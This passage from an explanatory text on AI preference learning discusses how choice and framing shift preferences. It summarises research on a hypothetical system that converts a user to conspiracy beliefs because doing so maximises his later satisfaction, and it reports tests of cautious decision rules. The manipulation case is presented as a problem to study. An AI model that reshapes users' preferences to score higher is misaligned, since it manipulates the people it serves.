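Watching and asking can change preferences too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The wording of a question can also change the answer, as when more people favour a medical treatment described by its survival rate than the same treatment described by its death rate. If the shopper began with no preference and grew a little fonder of whatever she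 bought, her first few lunches might have been decided by chance and the rest by habit. An observer who assumed that her tastes were fixed would conclude that she had liked doughnuts all along.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when it can change them. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would hate the first exposure, valuing it at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who values each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

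Serving Bob's original preferences avoids this. But if he is already a believer when he first uses the system, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he starts to doubt. A system that serves his final preferences has even more reason to manipulate him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find fault with all of them. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every set of preferences Bob could come to have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing. In his case, that leaves only doing nothing.

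They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. If the system were coaxing Bob into learning the piano, which he hated until he could play, many people would approve. The two cases are mathematically identical, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers aim to govern how preferences develop, keeping the changes coherent, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These criteria are reasonable, but applying any of them to Bob takes the same kind of judgement. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

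### Acting cautiously

A system that treats its prior as possibly wrong can also change how it chooses actions based on its beliefs. The usual rule picks the action with the best average result. A common cautious rule, conditional value at risk, picks the action with the best average across only the worst tenth of the possibilities. In the earlier example of the guest and the peanut biscuit, if the chance of an allergy is only 1 per cent, the average value of offering the biscuit is +0.98, so a system using the usual rule offers it. The average in the worst tenth of cases is −8.2, so a system using the cautious rule offers something else.

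Bajgar and colleagues compared the two rules in the QVIRL tests described earlier, where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 100. They scored each rule under the true rewards, and also averaged its score over the worst tenth of the reward functions sampled by ValueWalk, the slow but accurate method.

| Method | True score, usual rule | True score, cautious rule | Worst tenth, usual rule | Worst tenth, cautious rule |
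|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75 | 76 | 60 | 62 |
| QVIRL | 71 | 67 | 49 | 50 |
| AVRIL (overconfident) | −22 | 37 | −86 | 14 |

Caution made little difference when the beliefs were accurate. It recovered much of the performance that AVRIL, the overconfident method, had lost, but AVRIL still scored only about half as well as the other methods. The demonstrators in these tests chose exactly as the methods assumed, so the tests don't show whether caution also helps when the assumed link between preferences and behaviour is wrong.

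A cautious rule can account only for dangers the system considers possible. If the system had given the guest's allergy a probability of zero, it would have offered the biscuit under either rule.
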